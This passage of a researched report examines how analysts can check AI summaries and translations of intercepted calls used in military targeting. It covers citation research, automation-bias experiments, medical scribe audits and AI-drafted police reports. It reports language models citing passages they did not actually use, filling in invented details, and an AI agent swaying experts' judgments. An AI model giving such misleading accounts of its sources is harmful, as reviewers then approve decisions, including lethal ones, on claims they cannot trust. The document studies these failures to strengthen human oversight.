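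Some words in a translation match no word in the original. For example, Arabic has no word for the "is" in "the road is open". *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) places such words just after the last word that has a match. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025), which describes two speech models, recommends timestamps for whole segments of a translation because those for single words can be inaccurate.

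A link to the whole sentence is also better for the analyst, who needs to hear "if the road is open" along with Khaled's name. Sentence matching can still produce errors. In *AlignAR* (2025), the best method for pairing Arabic and English sentences scored 0.993 out of 1 on easy legal texts but 0.844 on one set of hard documents. A service that translates each utterance separately can avoid these errors by numbering each utterance and keeping the number with its translation.

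### Choosing the supporting passage

The harder task is to connect the summary with the right sentence of the translation. A model can add citations as it writes, by taking the call with numbered lines and putting a line number after each sentence of the summary. This takes only an instruction, but the model may leave sentences uncited. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that citations sometimes began only after one or two unsupported sentences. This matters in an intelligence summary because the opening sentence often carries the main point. The paper also reports that models favoured the documents that came first.

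Another method is to select the evidence before writing. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had a model copy out relevant passages, group them into planned sentences, and then write each sentence from its own group. The passages serve as the citations. *AegisVox* (2026) applies a similar idea to spoken medical consultations. It first fixes a list of statements, each with a quotation from the transcript. Every item in the medical note must then cite a statement on the list and copy its quotation exactly, and the instructions require the model to preserve negation and uncertainty. For the intercepted call, any claim about Khaled would appear beside the quotation containing "might".

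Software can also look for support after the summary is finished, by comparing each summary sentence with the source and choosing the passages closest in meaning. This works on summaries from any model, including old ones. However, the closest passage may share only the claim's subject, and the search will usually return a passage even when none supports the claim.

### Citation recall and precision

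In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) define two scores that later research often uses. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation is useful if its statement is fully supported and the citation either supports the statement on its own or is necessary to the combined support.

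Suppose a summary of the call between Samir and Adel contains these four statements:

| Statement | Lines cited | Full support? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adel's son has a fever, and Samir will visit on Friday. | 2 (the fever), 9 (the visit) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Samir is short of money. | 5 (money), 7 (Adel's car) | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Khaled will deliver the item tomorrow. | 11 (the remark about Khaled) | No | 0 of 1 |
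| Samir owns a van. | None | No | None |

Citation recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Citation precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

The citation for Khaled scores zero, although it points to the right line and is the one an analyst most needs to open. The scores measure whether a reader can rely on a claim without checking it. For someone who does check, a link from a false claim to the sentence it distorts is very useful, so a benchmark for intercepts should count such links separately from those that lead to an unrelated part of the call.

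### How often the citations hold up

The test closest to intelligence work is *Where did you get that?* (2025), by B, Conroy and colleagues. The work began at a 2023 summer conference of the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University. Software found the three source sentences closest in meaning to each summary sentence, and analysts judged whether those three supported it. On news and reports about cyber threats, at least 74% of the summary sentences had full support. On a messier collection of social media posts and news about disasters, 58.9% did. Phone calls are probably more like the messier collection.

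Those figures are for summaries in which GPT-3.5 paraphrased sentences that another program had extracted. Links for summaries that GPT-3.5 wrote directly from the documents were worse in all three collections. The samples were small and the model is now old. Specialists in cyber security judged that links gave full support more often than analysts without that background did, and this finding probably doesn't depend on the model. A reader who doesn't know the subject may reject a good link, or fail to see why it is relevant.

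*sui-1* (2026) shows how much training can help. Its model, built to write summaries with citations, reached 84% accuracy as judged by another language model, while the models it was compared against reached 43–56%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 general models that write research reports using web search. The strongest had working links more than 94% of the time and relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the facts they cited were accurate only 39–77% of the time. An intelligence service that checked only whether its links opened the right call could similarly overestimate how well the audio supports its summaries.

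Results differ on whether it is better to add citations while writing an answer or afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, mostly using one small model. Human raters found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations added during writing. On a set of factual claims, however, 94% of the citations added during writing were correct, but they included only 27% of the expected citations. Of those added afterwards, 75% were correct, and they included 74% of the expected citations.

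Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's citation recall was 74% when it cited as it wrote, but 27% when citations were added afterwards. In the latter case, though, the model wrote its answer from memory, and the search for sources came only after that. A model that summarizes a call has the call as input, so this result is weak evidence against adding links after the summary is written.

Selecting evidence first mainly saves time. Slobodkin and colleagues reduced the cited text per sentence in news summaries from about 844 tokens to 93 and cut the effort of checking facts by more than half. The share of sentences that software judged fully supported fell from 88.7% to 79.5% in the summaries but rose from 49.8% to 78.7% in answers to questions. Shorter evidence is easier to check but may leave out something the claim needs, such as the condition about the road.

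A document's language also affects whether models cite it correctly. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same English statements and source documents, but changed the language of the document that each model should cite. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right document 85.9% of the time when it was in English and 67.3% when it was in Arabic. For Gemma 3 27B, the gap was 8 points. In an analyst's summary that draws on English reports and Arabic calls, the links to the calls may therefore be less reliable. Citing a translation that keeps the original line numbers could avoid part of this problem.

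### Citing a passage the model did not use

A citation can support a claim even though the model got the claim from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also influenced it. They had a model answer questions with citations, copied a few words of each answer into another document, and ran the model again. The added words contained no evidence, so if the model then cited that document, it was probably matching words. With the added words, the model cited random documents 12% of the time and relevant documents that it had not cited before 57% of the time.

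Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still available. Such switches happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set of web questions.

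When the researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time. In the control, without the planted words, it cited the passage every time, so the high rate came from how the researchers had chosen the passages, not from the planted words. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for passages cited elsewhere may have a similar explanation.

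An unfaithful citation in a target file does little harm if the cited words establish the claim, but it is more dangerous when they only seem to. Suppose a model calls Khaled a courier because an earlier summary did, but cites the line about "the thing". A reviewer who opens the link finds a sentence that roughly fits and has no reason to look for the earlier summary, where the mistake began.

### What a link leaves out

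Even a perfect link leads only to what the summary mentions. If the summary omits Adel's remark about his car, an analyst who opens every link will still miss it. Software could mark the parts of a call that no claim cites. This might work well for a short call, but in a long one most of the text would be marked.

A link to the audio cannot show which meaning of an ambiguous word the speaker intended. An analyst may hear the Arabic word for "payment" clearly and still need the rest of the conversation to rule out its other meaning, the grip of a weapon.

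A reader who doesn't know Arabic gains little from playing the audio. He may notice laughter or a long silence, but he can't tell whether Adel said "sayyara" or "tayyara". *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) compared raters who judged citations in the source language with raters who judged them in English. Agreement was above 90% in both settings for every language except Japanese. The result is encouraging for checking claims against translated passages, but raters who read the same mistranslation can also agree with one another.

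### Claims drawn from many calls

The claim "Khaled regularly brings Adel parts for his car" might rest on five calls. A battery comes up in one, a tyre in another, and a third shows that Adel owns the car. No single call supports the whole claim. The claim also assumes that the Khaled in each call is the same man, which needs separate evidence. If the link to each call had an independent 90% chance of leading to the right passage, all five would do so only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

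Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, built a method for checking claims in text that has been summarized several times. It searches the texts from the previous round for sentences that support or contradict a claim in the final text, gives a verdict, then repeats the search one round further back until it reaches the source. For example, if a weekly report calls Khaled a courier, and the daily digest supports the claim but the translated call does not, the method would place the error in the digest. It outperformed the alternatives they tried, but it requires the service to keep every intermediate text. It also can't detect a misheard word if the earliest saved text is a transcript.

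The evidence for a claim may also lie outside the obvious documents. Metropolitansky and Larson had people check 560 claims about news stories, each of which came with 9 or 10 articles. For 13% of the claims, those articles were not enough, and someone had to search the wider collection. A claim such as "Khaled has never mentioned a weapon" is even harder to check, because the checker would need every call he made, including any the service failed to record.

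### Deleted recordings and closed files

A link stops working when the service deletes the recording, which Unit 8200 typically did after about a month. Storage space is a poor reason to delete calls that support a nomination. Ordinary phone audio takes up about 8 kilobytes a second, so a three-minute call needs 1.4 megabytes. If 1,000 nominations rested on three such calls each, the recordings would take up 4.3 gigabytes. Privacy rules or secrecy may be better reasons, but then someone should check the call before it is deleted.

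The link should store the recording's identifier and the time in seconds, not just a word's position in the transcript. If the service later runs better speech recognition on the call, the word's position can change but its time in the recording will not. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on podcast fact-checking, recommends storing a piece of the transcript with the episode and the start and end times. Links to intercepts could use the same format, identifying the call instead of the episode.

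Classification can also prevent the person who nominates Khaled from checking a summary against the recording. An agency may keep the recording on a more restricted network than the target file, for instance because the audio would reveal how the agency obtained it. The nominator then has a reference to a call that he is not allowed to hear. A linguist with access could listen on his behalf and add a note on the exact words and any doubts. This would protect the source, but the nomination would have to wait for the linguist.

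Links save only a few minutes of listening when a summary covers a few short calls. Playing 20 seconds around each of ten claims takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds, while playing three three-minute calls in full takes nine minutes. For a nomination, the extra time seems well worth it, because the full calls may contain what the summary left out. Links are more useful when an analyst has to find a few relevant sentences in hundreds of calls.

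Public accounts of military systems describe only parts of the link between a summary's claims and the source audio, such as the extra step that Israeli users take to reach a call's audio and the report numbers in American target folders. They don't show whether individual claims in a machine summary link to particular seconds of a recording, or how often such links are right. An armed force could find out by having linguists check 200 randomly chosen claims, which would take only about 17 hours at five minutes per claim.

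## Experiments on how people rely on machine summaries and translations

A link to the recording helps an analyst catch a mistake only if the analyst opens it and is willing to believe the recording over the summary. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine failed to flag, makes both less likely. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when an analyst nominates Khaled because the summary says he "will deliver the item". An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, as when the filter misses the call about the battery and the analyst concludes that nobody asked Khaled for one.

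Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, whoever supplies it, can lead to the same wrong nomination as automation bias. An analyst who has long suspected Khaled would accept a linguist's gist calling him a courier as readily as a machine summary that did so. An analyst with automation bias would accept the machine summary even if it contradicted his own suspicions.

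Relying on a tool that is usually right is not in itself a bias. Suppose one summary in twenty is wrong, checking one takes five minutes, and an analyst sorting calls wastes 20 minutes on each wrong one. Each check then saves an average of only one minute (0.05 × 20), so the analyst is right not to check. If the same summary supports a nomination, a mistake could kill someone, which justifies spending the five minutes.

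### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

One of the largest experiments in a military setting used pictures instead of language. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested, and whether its advice was right.

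Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance that they would change it was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a modest background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A brief introduction to language models might therefore make analysts more trusting, though the study compared different people and did not train anyone. These figures count every change, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure willingness to follow advice more than bias.

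Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated right advice from wrong. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

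The cadets followed wrong advice less often, but this may be partly because they were much better at the task. They had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the experiment can't establish that military training caused it.

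Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. They count people as following advice only if they switch to it, and their totals seem to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The study has 516 trials for cadets, close to the 524 expected if everyone was included, given five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets and AI advice in four rounds out of nine.

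Rejecting correct output can still be deadly. According to the paper, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. An analyst who has decided that Khaled is a courier could similarly dismiss an accurate summary about a car battery.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

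*Black Box Warfare* reports two experiments on targeting decisions with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, for which the researchers rebuilt the interface of a real system that supports such decisions, according to the abstract reprinted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that, contrary to what critics of military AI usually fear, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and more detailed information closed it.

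These results seriously challenge the idea that soldiers simply defer to machines. But comparing two sources does not show whether people can tell a good target from a bad one. If officers in a hypothetical study approved 80% of the targets proposed by analysts and 60% of those proposed by software, they would be showing less trust in the software, but they might still be approving its wrong targets as often as its right ones.

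The caution also depends on knowing that a machine was involved, and reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from software. Style is a poor guide to whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which reviewers misclassified a substantial share of medical abstracts written by ChatGPT.

Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. He also considers the number of targets a greater danger than automation bias, because software can propose far more lawful targets than people could find. His argument is theoretical, but more targets would also mean more checking, since each one takes someone's time.

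### Readers who don't know the language

Participants in the aircraft experiment could look at the picture again. An analyst who doesn't know Arabic can't check a translation against the original in that way, and is more like the 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington who played a short game for *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. They read four short messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Two of the four translations contained errors.

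In one message, the woman said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct picture showed a floor covered in writing, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on which visitors had written favourite foreign words. The sticky notes matched the mistranslation, as the bulldozer matched the false threat in the Israeli Facebook case.

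Misleading translations cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth of the odds with correct translations, so someone who is right 90% of the time with a correct translation would be right only half the time with a misleading one. Errors had no significant effect on people's confidence in their choices.

Visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice any kind of error, including clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted in an earlier check. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the changes in meaning. Only the 36 visitors with high proficiency noticed all the errors, and misleading translations did not make their choices significantly worse. A basic language course may therefore do little to help an analyst check a translation, although the visitors with some Spanish varied widely in ability.

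Xiao and colleagues found that visitors who did not know the language relied on bad translations mainly because they did not know what else to do, not because they assumed the translations were right. After losing points because of a misleading translation, they compared the English with the Spanish more often, but this did not help. Telling such readers to be more sceptical is unlikely to solve the problem, because they could reject every translation and still not know which ones were wrong.

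### Aids for checking a translation

Some aids let people check a translation without learning the language. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) studied 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. They showed them 20 pieces of Covid-19 guidance with Spanish machine translations. Half the translations were good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and half needed review by a bilingual person. Participants judged each translation first without an aid, then with one of four aids.

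Back-translation turns the machine's Spanish back into English so the reader can compare it with the original. For the question table, a language model writes questions about the original text and answers them twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. A mismatch between the answers suggests an error. The other two aids were a model's written assessment of the translation and coloured highlights on suspect words.

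| Aid | Right decision after using the aid | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

All the aids except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The written assessments led participants to change the largest number of right decisions to wrong ones, yet participants rated them as helpful as the question tables, so analysts' opinions would be a poor way to choose between the two. The aids also made people too suspicious at times, since participants changed from right to wrong more often when the translation was good. In an intelligence office, this would mean sending more sound translations to already busy linguists.

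The results do not transfer directly to intercepts, because these participants could read the original but not the translation, while an analyst may read only the English. Translating the English summary back into Arabic would give him a text he can't read. A second English translation of the call, made by a different model, might help him check the summary, but both models could make the same mistake. Highlights might help him more than they helped these participants, who saw them on Spanish words they couldn't read.

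Doctors face higher stakes, but they too know what the original says. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues had physicians decide whether to show patients machine translations of emergency department discharge instructions. Automatic estimates of translation quality helped the physicians rely on translations more appropriately, and back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors that the estimates often missed. The two methods may therefore be useful together. But in earlier research that Ki and colleagues cite, back-translation made people more confident without making their decisions more accurate.

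### Warnings, explanations and time pressure

A warning about the tool can make people rely on it less. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions (11.7% and 11.4%). The advice was equally likely to be right in either case, so the warning may have prevented helpful changes as well as harmful ones. A note on one doubtful word would be more selective, but none of these experiments tested one.

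Explanations have had mixed results. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made personnel more willing to accept the machine's recommendations and, according to the abstract, more thoughtful about them. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. For a summary, a link to the caller's own words seems safer than a model's explanation of why its summary is accurate.

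The evidence on time pressure is thin. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers to match AI advice, or otherwise revised them after receiving it, about 3.5 percentage points more often. But those rounds gave people less time and also made the aircraft harder to see, and they always came last. It is also sensible to rely more on advice when the aircraft are harder to see. Participants had no quota of targets or queue of 300 summaries, and the experiment did not vary how long a check took.

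Another review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more errors from automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better summaries could therefore lead to worse checking, but fewer errors may still get through. With invented numbers, if 10% of summaries are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, errors remain in 3% of all summaries. If a better model is wrong 2% of the time and complacent reviewers catch only 30% of its errors, errors remain in 1.4%. The remaining errors would probably be the most believable ones.

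### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One common proposal is to have people form their own view before they see the machine's output. Participants in the aircraft and Covid-19 studies mostly kept their first answers, but because all of them decided first, those studies can't show how much it helped. Xiao and colleagues note that designs that force people to think before accepting an output have shown promise in other tasks.

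*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI agent. They had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme or end it. Four questions of method each had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, though it had to argue honestly. The specialists chose the answer it favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

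Even specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). The effect was much larger than in the aircraft experiment, perhaps because the agent gave reasons and the questions had no single right answer. Interpreting an intercepted phrase such as "bring the thing" may be more like answering those questions than judging the shape of a wing.

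When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A reviewer who asks an analyst why he considers Khaled a courier could therefore mistake the machine's reasoning for the analyst's own.

Both options in this trial were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The AI seems to have improved the work. According to the Chinese report, 6% of analyses made with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those made without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

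Making a judgment before seeing the machine's output is also harder with a summary than with a picture, because the reviewer has to listen to the call first. That requires a linguist and loses most of the time the summary was meant to save, so it is realistic only for the few calls on which a nomination is based.

### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

A person who makes the final decision may still fail to notice a false summary. Officials often answer worries about AI by pointing to the person in charge. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". To catch false summaries reliably, the reviewer must see the source, understand it, have time to examine it, judge it independently and be able to say no. The experiments offer some support for trusting a linguist who listens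 to the call, but very little for trusting a reviewer who has only the English summary.

Unlike the cadets, who could see the aircraft, a reviewer who has only the summary about Khaled can't discover that it left out the word "might". Even people who can open the source may ignore it. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (2025) found that most analysts who used a language model to interpret qualitative data judged it by whether the results seemed meaningful, not by its reasoning. Analysts who knew the limitations of such models preferred to look at the data themselves.

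The results for museum visitors with good Spanish show that understanding the source can protect a reader from a bad translation. But those visitors were reading short, clear sentences, while intercepted calls may involve a regional dialect and a bad phone line. The person who checked the Israeli translation of "payment" missed the error at first. In the MATERIAL programme, readers who had only English summaries of foreign speech selected documents barely better than the machine did alone.

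Cadets resisted most of the wrong advice within seconds, so a quick check may have some value. But a phone call takes longer to check than the shape of a wing, which is visible at a glance. None of these experiments tested reviewers on a real workload at the pace one Israeli officer described, 20 seconds per approval.

Reviewers find it hard to judge independently when they read the summary first. The trial with the 50 specialists suggests that a well-argued account can sway even experts who already have a view. Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all read the same summary. A second reviewer would add more by listening to the recording before reading anything about Khaled.

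The Israeli experiments are the best evidence that military personnel are willing to refuse a machine's recommendation, and American officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. But Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can cause errors even when no individual is biased, if it instructs staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Under such instructions, a reviewer may see a problem and still approve the target.

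All these experiments used volunteers and invented consequences, and most of the tasks were short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Covid-19 task 15. People who know that researchers are watching may check more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift, or less carefully because nobody will die if they are wrong. None of the studies asked people to approve phone-call summaries that contained known errors. Participants also faced little or no penalty for rejecting the machine's output, whereas an officer who rejects a summary may have to explain the delay to a commander who wants more targets.

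## Audits of similar systems in hospitals, police forces and courts

Doctors and police officers use language models for work much like summarizing intercepts. The software turns recorded speech into a short text, which other people rely on partly when they treat a patient or prosecute a suspect. Outsiders can inspect these systems. Researchers can run test recordings through a medical product, campaigners can request police records, and a defendant's lawyer can have a second linguist listen to a wiretap.

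### Medical scribes

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then edits and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 test consultations through three commercial scribes. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and models from two companies then tried to refute each suspected error against the transcript. At least one error remained after this check in 31.3% of the notes. Leaving out invented identities and dates, which a patient's record might have prevented, lowered the figure to 24.8%.

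Many of the errors resemble the change from "might" to "will" in the summary about Khaled. One note recorded a heart test as done when the clinic still had to arrange it, and another turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions. Two of the products described a physical examination for some telephone consultations, where none was possible.

The scribes also filled in details where speech was inaudible. A patient's name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, an inaudible answer about allergies was recorded as an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Clinical notes may encourage these errors by having a place for each detail. A target file also has places for a name, a location and a role, so a model that fills it in from a bad recording could make similar mistakes.

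The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the checking was. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a more lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0% of a sample of suspected errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12 of the confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine. Either the strict standard misses many errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any error they are shown. An armed force that announced an error rate for its summaries would also have to publish its checking standard for the rate to be informative.

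### What doctors change before they sign

These were test recordings, and nobody measured which errors a doctor would have caught. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The doctors assessed 356 drafts of their own visits, usually on the same day. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. If that last share held for all the notes, about 400 drafts contained such an error.

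The rate in a larger review seems much lower, but it is measured per sentence. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites the review, in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of nearly 13,000 sentences. If a note has 20 sentences and errors are independent, the chance of at least one hallucination in the note is about 26% (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

The Davis doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. These figures don't show how carefully doctors checked the drafts, because heavy edits may be only stylistic and an untouched draft may have needed no changes. The doctors saw nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed. To find out whether doctors check a note against the conversation, researchers would have to count how often they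 reopen the transcript or audio. None of these studies reports that number, so they don't help predict how often analysts would use a provenance link.

The doctor's memory is most useful for catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites three audits with human reviewers in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The paper also found that language models used as checkers performed close to chance at noticing what a note had left out. A doctor may remember that the patient mentioned weight loss and notice that the note omits it, but an analyst who never heard the call has no memory of Adel's remark about his car to compare with the summary.

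There is still a good case for scribes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a report from a Dutch-speaking heart clinic, describes more eye contact with patients and about 30% less time spent on documentation per visit. The same clinic's scribe once misheard the heart drug nebivolol and wrote that the patient "reports no fun". Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its product's notes and 20% of the doctors' own. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared only 18 pairs of notes. The machine's notes scored higher overall than the clinicians', at 37.1 against 34.6 out of 40, but slightly lower for accuracy.

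### When the scribe depends on an interpreter

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* is the medical test closest to machine summaries of translated intercepts. It used simulated consultations held through an interpreter. The interpretation contained 20 errors, of which one commercial scribe carried 11 into its note and another carried 12.

| Whose words the interpreter got wrong | Carried into the note by scribe A | Carried into the note by scribe B |
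|---|---|---|
| The patient's | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The clinician's | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The gap between the rows is large despite the small numbers. A likely explanation is that the scribes could use the clinician's original words but had to rely on the interpreter for the patient's. A model that summarizes a translated call relies on the translation for both speakers, so nearly all the translator's mistakes could end up in the summary.

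### Police reports drafted from body cameras

Draft One, from the American company Axon, writes a first draft of a police report from the sound recorded by an officer's body camera. An officer has to review and approve every report. According to Police Magazine, Axon says that American officers can spend up to 15 hours a week on what is essentially data entry, and that prosecutors and defence lawyers welcome the better reports. According to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), Axon claims to halve the writing time, which appeals to Michigan forces that can't find enough staff. Armies with too few linguists have much the same reason to want machine summaries.

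The evidence for the time saving is weak. A white paper from the ACLU (2024) cites a randomized trial in one department, in which officers with the software wrote their reports no faster than those without it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The article's writer, Matthew Guariglia, works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, but the department itself made the decision. Neither result is evidence about the software's accuracy.

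The best-known error comes from Heber City, Utah, where an AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant explained that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The department kept using AI and added more review. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) argues that this is the safest kind of error because nobody would believe it. It would be far harder to notice if a report said that a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had reached "toward" it, and that error could justify a shooting.

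Draft One seems to have no public error rate to compare with the scribe audits. One obstacle was that the software did not keep its first draft, so once an officer had copied the text into a report and edited it, nobody could tell who had written which words. EFF investigated records from dozens of police agencies and found that there was no record of whether an inaccuracy or lie in a report came from the officer or the AI. According to Policing Insight, some police chiefs did not know which reports had begun as AI drafts.

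If a defendant's lawyer asks whether "into his waistband" was the officer's own wording, the draft would show it, whereas the signature on the final report does not. Some might defend discarding drafts because the officer signs the final report and answers for it in court, which makes a draft no more important than a crossed-out note. That argument would be convincing if officers reliably rewrote whatever did not match their memory.

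California's Senate Bill 524, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a disclosure of AI use on every page of an AI-assisted police report. Police1 reports that departments must also keep the original draft and the footage or audio behind it. Utah already required disclosure. EFF called the California law a good first step. An investigator who has the draft, the final report and the recording can see whether the machine or the officer introduced an error. An intelligence service could allow the same check by keeping the machine summary, the analyst's edited version and the recording of the call.

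Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, warns that a company selling police forces both equipment and report-writing software has an interest in how the reports describe the equipment. He cites no AI-drafted report that this interest has shaped. A contractor that supplied both a targeting program and the summaries used to judge its results could have a similar conflict of interest.

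### Wiretap translations in criminal trials

A defence team that doubts a translation first needs the recording. It can then hire a linguist to write a rival translation from it, mark the passages that differ, and ask the court to hear both linguists. American courts disagree on whether a defendant may also question the government's interpreter. *A Defendant’s Right to Confront His Translated Statements* (2014) explains that some courts treat the interpreter as a mere "language conduit", while one appeals court holds that interpreting involves independent analysis, so the defence may cross-examine the interpreter.

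The best-documented case is that of Rabei Osman, an Egyptian accused of planning the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people. Italian police had recorded him, and in the Italian translation he told an associate that the attack was his project. An Italian court convicted him. Spanish court linguists then listened to the recordings and heard neither that claim nor any mention of al-Qaeda, according to Serranò (2012), in *Algunos problemas jurídicos relativos al caso de los atentados*. They listened again to a cleaned-up recording with the Italian interpreters present, and all the Spanish experts again agreed that it did not contain the sentence. One interpreter had translated from an Arabic transcript without hearing the tapes.

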